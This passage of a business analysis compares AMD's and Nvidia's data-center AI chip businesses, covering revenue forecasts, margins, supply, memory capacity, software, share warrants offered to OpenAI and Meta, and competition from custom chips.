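Nvidia forecasts that its total revenue will grow 12%, helped by an extra week in the quarter. Data centers account for about 93% of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that share, and without the extra week, its data-center revenue would be about $112 billion, or roughly nine times AMD's. The forecast increase in Nvidia's total revenue, $14.2 billion, is more than AMD's entire revenue in the third quarter.

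AMD expects the gap to keep narrowing. It forecasts that total revenue will grow more than 80% in 2027 and that data centers will bring in over 80% of it. With 2026 revenue of about $52 billion, that implies at least $75 billion from data centers. Nvidia's latest quarter is equivalent to $430 billion a year, which is less than six times that amount. Nvidia would have to more than double that pace in 2027 to keep its current lead over AMD.

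EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) reports that AMD expects its server revenue to double, so server processors will account for much of AMD's increase. Faster growth in AI chips wouldn't prove that AMD had won orders from Nvidia either. If Nvidia still sold everything it could make, AMD could gain market share entirely by meeting demand that Nvidia couldn't.

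### Has competition lowered Nvidia's prices?

Any leverage over Nvidia might show up in its gross margin, which was 74.9% in the latest quarter on Nvidia's adjusted measure. Nvidia forecasts 71% to 72% for the next quarter. On $130 billion of revenue, that drop would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion to $5 billion.

Price cuts for customers that had AMD as an alternative could explain part of the fall, but higher costs could too. AMD has also said that memory and other components are becoming more expensive, and it expects its own adjusted gross margin to slip from 56% to about 55%. Nvidia is introducing a new generation of systems, and new systems usually cost more to make at first.

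Nvidia could cut its prices by a quarter and still have a gross margin well above AMD's. At a 75% gross margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make, so a price of $75 would leave a margin of 67%. A buyer that won such a cut could save more than a warrant is likely to be worth, so even a small AMD order might pay for itself by making the buyer's threat to switch believable.

Both AMD deals would suit a buyer looking for leverage over Nvidia, because each buyer can stop after one gigawatt. But Meta's custom chip is evidence that it wants more than leverage. It could have put pressure on Nvidia by ordering standard AMD chips, without the work of specifying and testing its own version.

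### Why buyers choose AMD

The warrant is one of several reasons to buy AMD's chips, and some of the others apply equally to customers that receive no shares.

#### Supply

The simplest reason to buy AMD's chips is probably a shortage of Nvidia's. Nvidia's supply commitments, which include the components and manufacturing it has promised to buy, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia would be unlikely to commit to that much more if it expected to lose customers.

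Buying from AMD only partly solves the problem, because AMD can't meet all its demand either. It competes with Nvidia for wafers, memory and packaging, so it can add to the total supply of AI chips only if it gets parts that Nvidia hasn't reserved. A very large early order helps because it gives AMD a reason to reserve components years ahead and gives the customer an early claim on the chips.

If most of AMD's orders come from demand that Nvidia can't meet, they should weaken once Nvidia can supply everyone. OpenAI and Meta will probably decide on many of their optional gigawatts after Nvidia's new supply arrives, so those decisions will test this better than the orders they have already placed.

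#### Memory

The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, which lets a customer hold a large model on fewer chips. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each taking up one byte, would need 2,000 gigabytes. It would fit on five MI455X chips, compared with seven of AMD's previous generation, which have 288 gigabytes each. Real systems need extra memory for users' requests, but more memory per chip still reduces the number of chips needed.

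Su told analysts that the MI455X leads in memory capacity, and that Helios has a larger lead in memory bandwidth, which is how fast chips can read stored data. Both matter for running models, the main purpose Zuckerberg gave for Meta's order. AMD has an interest in these comparisons, and a chip with more memory isn't necessarily faster or cheaper for every model.

#### Cost per unit of work

AMD says Helios offers "leadership inference tokens per dollar", meaning that a customer gets more output from a running model for the same money than from competing systems. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This measure is more useful than the price of a chip because it also reflects speed and, depending on the calculation, electricity and other running costs.

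For OpenAI and Meta, the warrant lowers this cost. Suppose an AMD system and an Nvidia system have the same price and produce the same amount of text. A warrant worth 20% of AMD's price would make AMD's output 20% cheaper, even without better technology. Microsoft and Oracle get no such reduction as far as AMD's filings show, so their orders are better evidence that Helios is competitive without a warrant.

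#### Software

Software used to be a reason to avoid AMD, because customers had written much of their code for Nvidia's chips and had to adapt it for AMD's. Su said that ROCm 10, the latest version of AMD's software, can find and fix in hours performance problems that used to take engineers weeks, and that customers are using their own AI agents to do similar work. Anthropic moved a model in a weekend, which supports Su's account, though AMD chose that example to tell investors.

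Easier switching should lead more customers to replace Nvidia with AMD, because they can move existing work without waiting for a new project. But it also makes customers less loyal to AMD. If AI agents can adapt a model to AMD's chips in a few days, they can probably adapt it to a competitor's just as quickly.

#### A second source

Many large buyers want a second supplier in case the main one raises prices or can't deliver. Bob O'Donnell thinks AMD's incentives explain some of its sales, but that demand for an alternative to Nvidia matters more. His view fits the cases of Microsoft, Anthropic and Oracle, which all took Helios racks, apparently without receiving a warrant from AMD.

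The AI Report claims that AMD's equity pays for OpenAI's whole purchase, which would mean that the shares explain the order and demand for an alternative to Nvidia hardly matters. AMD describes the warrant as "a material inducement", which gives this view some support, but OpenAI must still pay for its first gigawatt without the shares.

Demand for a second source can't fully explain the timing of the orders. Buyers already wanted an alternative to Nvidia in 2024, when AMD had about 5% of the AI chip market, and OpenAI was still using AMD's chips only on a limited basis when it signed. AMD then began offering a complete rack and warrants for its shares. OpenAI and Meta signed months before the rack was available. Microsoft and Anthropic announced their deals in the week AMD launched it, and apparently received no warrants. Oracle had also ordered early, in October 2025, apparently without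 a warrant, so AMD didn't need to offer shares for every early order. The pattern still suggests that the shares helped AMD get the largest commitments early, and that the product mattered more afterward.

### Competition for second place

AMD may have won some of its orders from suppliers other than Nvidia. OpenAI is developing its own chips with Broadcom, Meta has its MTIA chips, and Google supplies its AI chips to other companies, including Anthropic. If OpenAI hadn't signed with AMD, it might have put more money into its own chips instead of buying more from Nvidia.

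According to 东方财富网, customers choosing between their own chips and AMD's GPUs compare cost, flexibility and deployment time. A company can design a chip to suit its models closely, but the design takes years, and the models may change in the meantime. A GPU is available sooner and can run a wider range of models. Meta's custom AMD chip is a compromise between the two, so it may compete with Meta's own MTIA chips for some work as much as with Nvidia's GPUs.

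Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies give a rough idea of how much business AMD could have taken. In its latest quarter, Nvidia received $60.1 billion from these "hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion from other data-center customers. Revenue from the other customers rose 195%, which implies that hyperscale revenue rose only about 71%. If hyperscale revenue had grown as fast as Nvidia's whole data-center business, it would have been nearly $14 billion higher.

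AMD can't account for most of that difference, because its AI chips brought in less than $4.3 billion from all customers. The hyperscalers' own chips are a likelier cause. Some of the difference may not be lost sales, because when a hyperscaler rents Nvidia chips from a company such as CoreWeave, Nvidia counts the revenue from those chips in its other category.

AMD also earns money when some of its rivals succeed. For example, it sells server processors for use with OpenAI's custom chips. It is working with Cerebras to combine Helios with Cerebras's chips for services that need very fast answers, and it has agreed to buy Taalas, which designs specialized chips for running models. But when a customer chooses its own AI chips, AMD can at best sell it the accompanying processors, whereas every Helios rack includes 72 GPUs.
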